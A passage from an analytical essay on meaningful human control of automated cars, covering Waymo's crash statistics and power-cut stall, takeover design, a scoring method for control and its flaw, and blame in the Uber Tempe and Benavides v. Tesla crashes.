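If the cars could have crossed safely without requesting a check, the company, rather than a driver, under-delegated. Waymo says it set up the checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", a phrase it also used about its test driver in 2018. The checks were probably sensible then, when the fleet was small and the company knew less about its software. But a power cut causes many cars to send requests at once. If 1,500 cars had each sent one request at the same moment, the roughly 70 agents Waymo later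 reported having on duty would have had about 21 each to answer.

A car waiting at a dark junction is unlikely to crash, so comparing q with r misses most of the harm unless we also count the delay to the ambulance. Regulators face a similar problem if they require a human on board for safety and keep the requirement after it is no longer needed.

The backlog may not explain everything. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have been unable to reach anybody. The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show that the cars could have managed alone either, because it doesn't separate the crossings an agent confirmed from the rest. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

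Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This corrects the under-delegation only if the software handles these junctions well; otherwise Waymo is now over-delegating.

### How often driverless cars crash

The best evidence that people may be keeping too much from automation comes from driverless taxis. Teoh and colleagues, who work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), studied the crash reports that US regulators required from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes met this standard.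 Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles in the same areas, according to Collision Repair Mag. Both totals leave out motorways. The resulting rates are 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at their overall rate.

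Waymo reports that, over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. In San Francisco, it finds 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, compared with the institute's figure of 35 per cent. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and count different kinds of crash, but the measured benefit depends on which crashes are included.

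The institute's study is independent of Waymo but relies on the company's mileage data and on crash descriptions written by the operators. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, gives a reason to be careful with such descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model classified only seven that way from the operators' descriptions.

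Jang's study compares the types of crash that automated cars and human drivers have, so it does not need mileage data and can include every operator. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Single-vehicle crashes also make up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

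Empty taxis complicate injury comparisons because they have no passengers to hurt. Jang finds that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, which accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often crashes injured somebody. Waymo's injury figures may therefore overstate how well its cars drive. But empty seats can't explain why Waymo had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

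### From an average to a single takeover

These figures suit someone deciding whether to drive across Phoenix or take a driverless taxi, but they are much less useful for judging a takeover. The human crash rates mostly describe people who were already driving, whereas r is the risk for someone who has just taken control and may still be working out what is happening. Using those rates for r therefore makes takeovers look safer than they are. But drivers tend to take over when something looks wrong, and q may then be far above its average.

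Teoh and colleagues also limit their results to the driverless vehicles they studied, so Waymo's record is no reason for someone supervising partial automation to rely on the car to deal with a stationary lorry.

Careful drivers may object that the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo accepts that it compares its cars with the status quo, not with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that included a more demanding benchmark, human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

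To match Waymo's rate in the institute's study, a driver would need to have fewer than a third as many crashes as the average driver. Some people probably do, but drivers who overrate themselves also believe they do, and hardly anyone has driven far enough to find out. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, an average driver who covers 10,000 miles a year has a reportable crash about once in 25 years. About two-thirds of such drivers would go ten years without one, so a clean record over that period is weak evidence of unusual skill.

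### The value of driving oneself

Even a driver who is right about q and r may have good reasons to drive. Santoni de Sio and Fossa point out that many people enjoy driving and express themselves through it. The way someone drives can also express moral values, such as respect for others or care for cyclists. Some people distrust the technology, or want to choose their own route to protect their privacy. Few of us judge the rest of life by safety alone, which is the standard that would make all these people wrong to drive whenever r is greater than q.

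The 1.5 additional crashes per 1,000 needless takeovers can hurt people who haven't agreed to the risk, such as a cyclist in the next lane. If the crashes hurt only the drivers who chose to take over, that choice would resemble mountaineering. In his white paper, Santoni de Sio cites a judge who called cars "potentially dangerous weapons", and he notes that the law places a high duty of care on drivers for this reason.

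Santoni de Sio and Fossa suggest that elected bodies, not individual users, should have the final say on how automated cars distribute harm when a crash is unavoidable, because such choices affect everyone on the road. The same reasoning seems to apply to the choice between driving and using the automation, at least on busy streets. The case for leaving that choice to drivers is stronger on an empty road, where they mostly endanger themselves.

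### Nudging without forcing

In the white paper, Santoni de Sio assumes that nobody may force drivers to give up control, because this would violate their individual freedom. But he thinks a car may *nudge* them to do so, and not just inform them neutrally that they should. Nudging means making the safer choice easier or more prominent while leaving drivers free to refuse. For example, locking the steering wheel would be force, but a car could offer to take over on a motorway at night and let the driver accept by pressing a button once.

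He doesn't argue for the assumption about freedom, and it has limits. The law already stops people from driving when they are drunk or can't see well enough. If automation became so safe that a sober driver was as dangerous compared with it as a drunk driver now is compared with a sober one, it would be hard to explain why only drunk drivers were banned. Partial automation is nowhere near that safe, so the assumption is reasonable for now.

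Nudges towards automation can also lead to over-delegation. A driver who accepts partial automation has to supervise it, but may stop watching. A maker that charges for the feature has a financial reason to recommend it too often. Santoni de Sio allows for nudges towards taking control as well as giving it up. He also wants the car to show drivers clearly what is happening and what they are supposed to do. In Mountain View, the car would have had to show the test driver, in the moment before he swerved, that a motorcycle was coming up on his right.

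## Designing for meaningful human control and measuring it

A clearer display might have helped the test driver in Mountain View, but Santoni de Sio would prefer a car that does all the driving on suitable motorways and leaves other roads to a person, so that nobody has to supervise the car while it steers.

He argues that such a car always responds to somebody's reasons. On ordinary roads it responds to the driver's, and on the motorway to those of the car's designers and the road's planners. Responsibility can then transfer along with the driving, provided engineers have properly designed and tested how the car and the road work together. The handover must also be legitimate, so a driver who tricked the automation into running on a farm track presumably couldn't blame the designers for a crash there.

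### Leaving the motorway

This design still requires a takeover, because somebody has to drive once the car leaves the motorway. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research in which drivers needed between two and 26 seconds to take over. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) gives an average of about six seconds, but adds that drivers may need more than 20 to work out how fast another vehicle is moving relative to their own. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 56 metres in two seconds and 722 metres in 26.

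Dividing the driving by type of road makes some takeovers predictable. The car's map shows a planned motorway exit several kilometres ahead, so the car can prompt the driver to take over minutes early, repeat the prompt, and stay on the motorway if the driver doesn't respond. Weather or road conditions, such as sudden fog or new roadworks, can still force other takeovers with much less notice.

In a car with conditional automation (level 3), the person in the seat has to be ready for these unplanned takeovers. The white paper instead prefers a design in which the automation, while it drives, is responsible for steering, watching the road and "back up performance", which means coping when something goes wrong. On SAE International's scale, that is closer to level 4 on the motorway.

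Level 3 automation leaves some of the hardest moments to someone who may have been reading, even though it seems to divide tasks clearly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving* (Santoni de Sio et al., 2022) reports a comparison between the tasks that each level of automation gives people and the skills people have. The comparison revealed a critical gap, especially around level 3. The argument for a clear division of tasks is much stronger when the car can finish its part of the trip without help.

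### When nobody responds

Such a car needs a safe fallback if its driver never takes over. Calvert and colleagues' paper on truck convoys describes how the ENSEMBLE project planned for this. In the least automated version, the driver of each truck had to take over. In a more automated version, the trucks would keep driving for some seconds and then stop in their own lane or the rightmost one. In the most automated version, they would stop somewhere safe, such as a fuel station. The project later dropped the middle version.

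Stopping in the lane is probably the easiest of these to engineer, but it transfers the risk to whoever is behind, like the motorcyclist in the earlier example of a sleeping driver. Stopping somewhere safer takes more time and more capable automation. Suppose a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour gives its driver ten seconds to respond, then brakes gently, slowing by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 278 metres in those ten seconds and another 193 while braking. The automation must be able to handle about 470 metres of road after alerting the driver, and more if it also has to reach the hard shoulder.

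Stopping can also be the wrong response. After roadworks, a short stretch of motorway may have no lane markings, and automation that relies on them will briefly be outside the conditions it was designed for. Calvert and colleagues suggest that an emergency stop may be excessive here, and that the automation should cope as well as it can. This is sensible for a gap of 50 metres, but too vague for engineers to implement. They have to decide how far the car may continue without markings, and someone has to be responsible for that decision.

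A car may also fail to detect that it has left its design conditions, in which case it will neither request help nor stop. Calvert and colleagues worry about minor malfunctions for this reason, since a major fault triggers the emergency procedure but a small one may go unnoticed.

### Displays and alarms

Calvert, Johnsen and George discuss the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and show what can happen without the clear displays that the white paper recommends. Sensor faults affected a new automatic control system, and the pilots could not intervene successfully because they did not understand the system or know that their aircraft had it.

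Too many signals can be as bad as too few. Operators of the automation that holds some ships in position at sea described their work to researchers as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once and the operators struggled to get an overview. Calvert, Johnsen and George conclude that people must perceive an alarm as real and relevant, and must be able to make a good decision in response. In trials of truck convoys, an extra display sometimes seemed to distract drivers.

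Designers largely lack an agreed way to tell a good display from a bad one. TNO (2023), a Dutch research organisation, found no clear criteria and few quantitative measures, so evaluators have to devise a method for each display. It proposed a 15-item questionnaire with seven-point scales. Such a questionnaire can establish whether drivers find a display clear, but those who do may still be wrong about what the car has detected. Pausing a simulator and asking drivers which vehicles the car has recognised would be a more direct test.

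Santoni de Sio and colleagues also suggest tailoring displays to individuals, since some people need more guidance than others. There is little evidence for tailoring them by personality. In a survey of 120 people, trust in automated driving was broadly similar across personality types. The researchers had planned a large simulator study of how personality affects takeovers, but the pandemic reduced it to two preparatory studies with one participant each.

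### The driving examiners' doubts

The white paper also calls for new training and licensing. Calvert and colleagues agree that truck drivers in convoys will probably need extra training, and compare them to airline pilots. But some driving examiners are sceptical.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners. The examiners thought that manufacturers were introducing driver assistance improperly, because nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that drivers understood it. But they opposed teaching drivers to monitor automation as part of driver training, because monitoring would take extensive training and personal qualities that not everybody has. They wanted systems that are intuitive, easy and fun to use, and that don't make monitoring a key part of driving.

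Some examiners doubted that people can learn these tasks at all, and thought drivers should not yet bear the responsibility. Others preferred drivers to learn from experience, but then it is unclear who is responsible for the car while its driver is still learning. Unlike an ordinary learner, the new owner of an automated car usually has no instructor.

Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence about what training can achieve, and the drivers DeGuzman trained did respond sooner to predictable failures. However, she had taught them where the automation would fail, not how to stay alert for hours while nothing happens. Training can probably give drivers much of the knowledge that tracing requires, but it may do little for their vigilance. Under a clear division of tasks, they would mainly need to learn when they may hand over the driving and how to take it back.

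### The evaluation cascade

To compare designs, engineers need some way to judge how much meaningful human control each one allows. In Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, the authors proposed a method for the tracing condition called the *evaluation cascade*. It covers four aspects:

- A: whether anyone or anything exerts operational control over the vehicle
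- B: whether a human is involved
- C: how well that person can understand and use the system
- D: how well that person can understand their moral responsibility for it

Assessors rate every potential agent on each aspect, using a six-point scale from 0 to 5. They take the best score for each aspect, then work down the list, lowering any score that exceeds the one above it to match. The final score for aspect D is the score for the whole system.

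Santoni de Sio and colleagues summarise an example in which a car can drive itself or let a person drive:

| Aspect | Best score | Score carried down |
|---|---|---|
| A: operation | 5 | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 4 |
| C: understanding and using the system | 2 | 2 |
| D: awareness of responsibility | 2 | 2 |

The car gets 2 out of 5. Something is clearly operating the car and people are clearly involved, but nobody understands the system or their own responsibility very well. Improving the steering would not raise the result, because a strong score in the cascade can't compensate for a weak one. This is a good feature, since an attentive driver who doesn't know the automation's limits is still a poor safeguard.

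The summary attributes the scores of 5 and 4 to the car's automated control system, although the rule for choosing the best score refers to *human* agents. Counting the automation makes sense, at least for operation. If only humans counted, the cascade would measure direct control, because a driverless taxi would score 0 for operation, and therefore 0 overall, however well its makers understood it.

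### When two people each know half

Taking the best score for each aspect creates a more serious problem. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility, but the best scores for C and D may belong to different people. Suppose an engineer understands the automation perfectly but thinks that crashes are the customer's problem, while the driver accepts full responsibility but barely understands the car:

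| | C: understands the system | D: understands their responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Best score per aspect | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If operation and human involvement also score 5, this car gets the maximum score under the cascade, even though it has the split between knowledge and responsibility that the tracing condition is meant to rule out.

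In mathematical terms, let *s*(*i*, *k*) be person *i*'s score on aspect *k*. For C and D, the cascade calculates

min over *k* of [max over *i* of *s*(*i*, *k*)],

whereas tracing requires

max over *i* of [min over *k* of *s*(*i*, *k*)].

The first quantity is never smaller than the second, because the best score on each aspect is at least as high as any one person's score on it. The cascade can therefore overrate a car in this respect but can't underrate it.

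Assessors could fix this by taking the lower of each person's scores on C and D, then using the highest of those as the car's score. The engineer and the driver would then each get 1, so the car would too. In the published example, this correction could lower the result of 2 but not raise it.

### What Tesla drivers reported

The cascade depends on assessors' judgements, but researchers can also ask drivers whether a car does what they want. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed 99 usable interviews, out of 103, with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of the company's more capable supervised system.

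The researchers searched the transcripts for places where words about a driving task, such as "brake", appeared near words such as "safe" or "trust". They then judged whether the car had behaved as the driver expected, and if so counted the driver's reason as tracked. Adding up their figures for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane gives these totals, which count remarks rather than people:

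| Driver's perception | Reason tracked | Reason not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers described feeling unsafe, the car had failed to do what they expected. But in 13 of the 50 safety-related remarks about such failures, drivers said they felt safe. Seven of these 13 remarks concerned braking. One driver nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another braked manually whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast, and had never felt unsafe. These two drivers apparently felt safe because of their own direct control, not because the automation tracked their reasons.

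Some exceptions seem to result from how the researchers classified the remarks. One driver was impressed when the car chose a lane that did not yet look faster but turned out to be. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reason, but the car arguably served his more distal reason of getting there sooner. The result can therefore depend heavily on which of a driver's reasons the researchers select.

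The overall pattern is also less surprising than it looks, because Suryana and colleagues inferred both the car's behaviour and the driver's feelings from the same remarks. A frightened driver is likely to describe the car as having done something wrong. More importantly, feeling safe is not the same as being safe, since drivers who over-delegate may feel perfectly safe until they crash.

### Judging drivers by the maker's instructions

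In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), the same group assessed both tracking and tracing. They returned to the interviews and checked whether emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane-departure avoidance each behaved as Tesla's specifications described, and whether drivers felt safe with each feature or trusted it.

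Lane-departure avoidance and blind-spot monitoring met both standards in more than 80 per cent of the relevant remarks. Emergency braking and collision warnings did so less often. This time, the researchers found no drivers who viewed a feature positively when it fell short. This is consistent with the exceptions in the earlier study, because a car can meet its maker's specification and still surprise its driver, or fall short of the driver's wishes without malfunctioning.

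To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues asked whether drivers stayed alert, kept their hands on the wheel, were prepared to take corrective action and accepted responsibility for the car. Drivers varied in how consistently they followed the safety instructions and how confident they were. Their answers also depended on whether they were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, which Tesla had warned users "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

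The choice of criteria is questionable. The researchers took them from Tesla's instructions, and assessed drivers rather than engineers because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers. But under the tracing condition, the responsible person can be a designer, and a company can't satisfy the condition just by naming someone. Keeping one's hands on the wheel is also a poor measure of knowledge. A driver could follow every instruction without knowing that the car might miss a crossing lorry, so researchers would probably learn more from a short quiz about the automation's limits.

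The sample is also unusual, because the researchers recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had granted access to Full Self-Driving Beta partly based on drivers' safety scores. Participants were probably keener on the technology than the average owner, and perhaps more careful. The interviews show how meaningful control can fail in daily use, but they don't measure how often it does.

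### Behaviour and felt responsibility

Interviews depend on people's memories, so the next step was to observe driving directly. Suryana's (2026) Delft doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, includes simulator experiments that compare drivers' perceptions of their control with measurements of their behaviour. The measurements captured some aspects of tracking during particular interactions between driver and car, but Suryana concludes that behaviour alone is not enough to infer tracing.

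This is plausible. If a driver keeps pulling the wheel against the automation, the data can show that the car is not doing what the driver wants. But two drivers may sit quietly with their hands on the wheel, one because she understands the car and is ready to act, the other because he thinks it needs no help. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask the drivers what they know and what they think their job is.

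Suryana also worked on making cars more responsive to people's reasons. He interviewed experts about everyday situations where the right manoeuvre is unclear, such as overtaking a cyclist. He then developed a supervisory layer that evaluates a car's possible paths against the reasons of the people involved. It works alongside the car's existing motion-planning software, so engineers don't need to design a new controller.

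In one of the short propositions he defended with his doctoral thesis in Delft, Suryana claims that the *only* way to keep people feeling responsible during automated driving is to make them continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, supervised automation has a basic problem, because a smooth and reliable car makes the road feel less dangerous. Designers could try to keep drivers worried, but this would tire them and remove much of the reason for buying the car.

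"Only" is a strong word here, especially as Suryana links the proposition to his chapters on the Tesla interviews, not to the simulator experiments. A professional instructor may feel responsible for a calm pupil on a quiet road because of the role they have accepted. If tasks were clearly divided, the person in the seat would not need to feel responsible for the driving while the automation was doing it.

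### Can a moral idea have a score?

Some critics think meaningful human control is too vague to be useful. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) quotes Ekelhof's complaint that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which people must apply them. Calvert sees the cascade as part of the answer because it produces a tangible score. But a score can be criticised for the opposite reason, that it makes a moral judgement look like a measurement.

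Santoni de Sio and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that ethical notions such as responsibility are not meant to be quantified and will always keep a qualitative element. They also hold that society must decide whose reasons a car should respond to, and that nobody should standardise this decision once and for all.

Going beyond a six-point scale is difficult. Calvert and Mecacci tried to do so in 2020 by using equations to model a highly automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist, taking account of both safety and arriving on time. They had to rely on assumptions where evidence was lacking, and they left out some influences, such as how society's values affect the level of danger people will accept. Someone has to settle that question to decide how much risk to the cyclist is acceptable to save a minute.

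The cascade takes the highest or lowest score, so assessors only need to put scores in order and needn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. They must still assume that a 3 for understanding the system is comparable with a 3 for moral awareness, which is harder to defend. Different assessors should also reach similar scores independently, or the result will mostly reflect who did the scoring.

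Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, offer an approach without scores. Besides the moral operational design domain, they recommend three properties:

- The people and the automation should have compatible representations of the situation and of each other.
- A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links should connect the automation's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

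They discuss an imaginary car whose maker emphasises its autonomous features in advertising but requires the driver to supervise constantly. The car doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention. It is clear without measurement that this driver's responsibility may exceed their ability. But "matching" responsibility to ability implies comparing them, and engineers choosing between two imperfect designs will want to know which comes closer to a match.

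The objection therefore counts against treating the score as a measurement of responsibility, but engineers can still use the score to find a design's weakest point. In the published example, the 2s for understanding and moral awareness give them a reason to work on those aspects before improving the steering. If a new version of the car scores 3, they have some evidence of progress.

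## How mistaking direct for meaningful control misplaces responsibility

A low score can tell engineers which part of a car to improve, but it can't tell a victim's family whom to blame. Many people would start with whoever was at the wheel. Defenders of meaningful human control think this is often unfair, and they give their reasons in several texts, none of which sets out the whole case step by step. Assembled from those texts, the *misallocation argument* runs as follows:

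1. It is fair to blame someone for what a car does only if they had the knowledge, capacity and opportunity to prevent it, either at the time or earlier.
2. The direct test counts a person as in control of a car if and only if they could have worked its steering or pedals at the moment of danger.
3. When a person shares the driving with automation, they may lack the knowledge, capacity or opportunity to prevent a crash, while the people who designed and approved the car had all three.
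4. So anyone who assigns blame by the direct test will blame some drivers too much and some makers and regulators too little, and will find nobody to blame when the driver's seat is empty.

The first premise draws on Santoni de Sio's 2016 white paper, where he warns that blaming people who don't meet these conditions is unfair and may also fail in court, however much politicians want to hold a human responsible for the machine. Calvert and colleagues support the third premise by pointing out that a manufacturer or legislator can assign responsibility to a driver but can't assign control in the same way, because telling people to be in control doesn't make them able to be.

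Under the direct test, direct control is both sufficient and necessary for blame. People who apply it blame drivers too much because they treat direct control as sufficient, and they excuse makers because they treat it as necessary. Few would defend the claim that it is necessary for ordinary cars, since a mechanic who leaves the wheel nuts loose is to blame for the crash even if he was at home when it happened. The claim that it is sufficient is more tempting, because a driver who could have braked and didn't has usually done something wrong.

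The third premise is only that drivers *may* lack what blame requires. Research on the limits of supervision makes this likely for many drivers, but it doesn't excuse any particular driver, so the argument has to be applied case by case.

### The people behind "the system"

Software can't deserve blame for a crash, so saying that "the system" was at fault doesn't settle who is responsible. Santoni de Sio told TU Delft, his university, that humans should be morally responsible for potentially dangerous driving, much as Article 36 had demanded for weapons. Anyone who uses the misallocation argument to shift blame away from a driver must therefore shift it to other people, such as an engineer who chose how long the car would wait before warning the driver, or an official who approved the design.

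Calvert and colleagues suggest that both the driver and the designers of the automation could have meaningful control at SAE levels 1 to 3, and that the designers are the main candidates at levels 4 and 5. They add that it may also be appropriate to hold the authorities who approve vehicles responsible.

These people can be hard to find, because dozens of employees may have contributed to one software setting. The direct test avoids this difficulty, but it can still give the wrong answer.

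### The opposite mistake

Someone who rejects the direct test may go too far and treat every distant influence on a car as control. Car makers influence almost everything their cars do, so on this view they would be to blame for almost all of it, and drivers who misused their cars could blame the manufacturer.

Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. Tesla designed the pedal to do this, but that hardly means Tesla was controlling the car when it left the road. The pedal position doesn't settle whether the driver was to blame either, because people sometimes press the wrong pedal or fall ill.

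The remedy is to apply the first premise to everyone. A driver who covers the camera to get some sleep is to blame for a resulting crash because they had the knowledge, capacity and opportunity to prevent it, even if the maker is also to blame for a camera that is easy to fool. An engineer who could not have foreseen a fault isn't to blame just because the fault was in their code.

### Moral crumple zones

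In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names the tendency to blame whoever is nearest to a failure after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can serve a similar purpose by taking the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. However, this protects the technology and the organisations behind it, at the operator's expense.

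Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it meant the valve was closed, but the valve had stuck open. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to handle a confusing situation with little practice at flying by hand at that height. In both cases, the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but other people had helped create the conditions for them.

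This can happen without anyone planning it. Reporters and investigators find the driver first because a camera may show exactly what the driver did in the last ten seconds, while a design decision may have been made years earlier in a meeting that nobody recorded.

Elish's idea explains who tends to be blamed, but not whether they deserve it. An operator can be a convenient scapegoat and also have behaved badly. How much of the blame is fair depends on what the operator knew and could have done.

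A moral crumple zone can also hide a responsibility gap, because blaming the person in the driver's seat for a crash makes that person look responsible even if nobody can fairly be held responsible.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Awad, Levine and colleagues tested whether people judge shared driving this way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), they asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. But when a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

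In partial automation, the car is the primary driver and the human the secondary. If the car misses a pedestrian and the human fails to brake, both have made mistakes, and people put less blame on the machine. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars. They also worried that juries would fail to push makers towards safer designs, and suggested that national safety rules might be needed instead.

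Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) came closer to the misallocation argument in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They asked participants to judge the responsibility of the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer for a crash, and the driver's ability to avoid it. Participants recognised that the automation had reduced this ability, but still put most of the blame on the driver.

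Blaming the driver looks like a mistake if responsibility depends on what the driver was able to do at the moment of the crash. However, participants may have been blaming the driver for an earlier choice, such as switching the automation on.

Liu and Du, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), found that participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had. This differs from Awad and colleagues' main result, possibly because each crash had one obvious culprit. In all these studies, participants read a short description of an invented crash, whereas a real jury may hear weeks of evidence about how a company designed its car.

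### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber employed an operator to sit in the car and supervise the automation. Calvert and colleagues had to rely on the NTSB's preliminary report, but the agency published a much fuller account in November 2019.

After detecting the pedestrian, the automation repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost the history it needed to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The operator was looking down towards her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

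The board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Its managers could review recordings of operators at work but rarely did. The board also listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

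The criminal case focused more narrowly on the operator in the driver's seat. In March 2019, a county attorney found no basis for criminal liability for Uber as a company, and recommended in the same letter that the police get an expert to work out what the operator would or should have seen. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

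The direct test gives the same answer as the prosecutors. The operator could have braked at any time, and nobody else could.

The car failed the tracking condition of meaningful human control because the driving system didn't respond to a pedestrian in the road. For the tracing condition, we have to ask who was in a position to understand this weakness and their own responsibility for it. The operator was in a better position than an ordinary car owner, because she was a trained professional and knew that the software was experimental. Long hours of monitoring may have dulled her attention, but they didn't make her look at her phone. Some of Uber's engineers and managers were also in a position to understand, because they knew, or could have found out, that the software didn't account for people crossing there and that an operator working alone would find it hard to stay alert. They also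 had the authority to change the software and the staffing.

On this test, the operator and some people at Uber share the blame. The main mistake in Tempe was that those at Uber received too little of the blame. It is much less clear that the operator received too much, since probation for a lesser offence is not a harsh penalty for looking at a phone when the job was to watch the road.

Prosecutors may have understood control correctly and still decided not to charge Uber, because they would have had to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and poor risk assessment may be blameworthy without being criminal. But a court convicted one person, while the managers who had removed her colleague faced no charge.

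### Four kinds of gap

Even a conviction may leave some responsibility for the crash in Tempe unassigned. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the term "responsibility gap" covers four problems. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term in 2004, was mainly concerned with the first, because machines that learn may do things nobody could have predicted.

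| Gap | What is missing | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | One operator pleaded guilty, and nobody at Uber faced charges |
| Moral accountability | Someone involved who can understand and explain what the system did | Engineers could explain the software's errors, at least after an investigation |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a system they answer for to the public | Arizona had allowed the tests but barely supervised them |
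| Active responsibility | People able and motivated to meet their obligations beforehand | Uber did little to keep its operators alert |

The gap in active responsibility was probably the most serious, because closing it might have saved the pedestrian, while closing the others could only have improved what happened afterwards. The gap in culpability was partial, since the operator was to blame but others were too.

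Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against fixing one of these problems and assuming that this will fix the others. Software that explained its decisions clearly would have helped Uber's engineers account for the crash, but it wouldn't have made managers review their recordings. Making an AI system a legal person that can pay damages wouldn't give anyone a motive to watch the road.

These gaps have old causes as well as new ones. Large organisations had trouble identifying who decided what long before they used machine learning. In Tempe, the system did not account for pedestrians away from a crossing because of a human design choice, not an unpredictable result of learning.

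### Benavides v. Tesla

In the second case, a jury had to assign each party a numerical share of the fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

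Judge Beth Bloom's pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the undisputed facts. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which had taken the car above the 45 miles an hour that the cruise control allowed on this road. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the car had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At his speed, he would have covered that distance in about 11 seconds. He also accepted that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's.

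The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning about them or apply emergency braking. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking.

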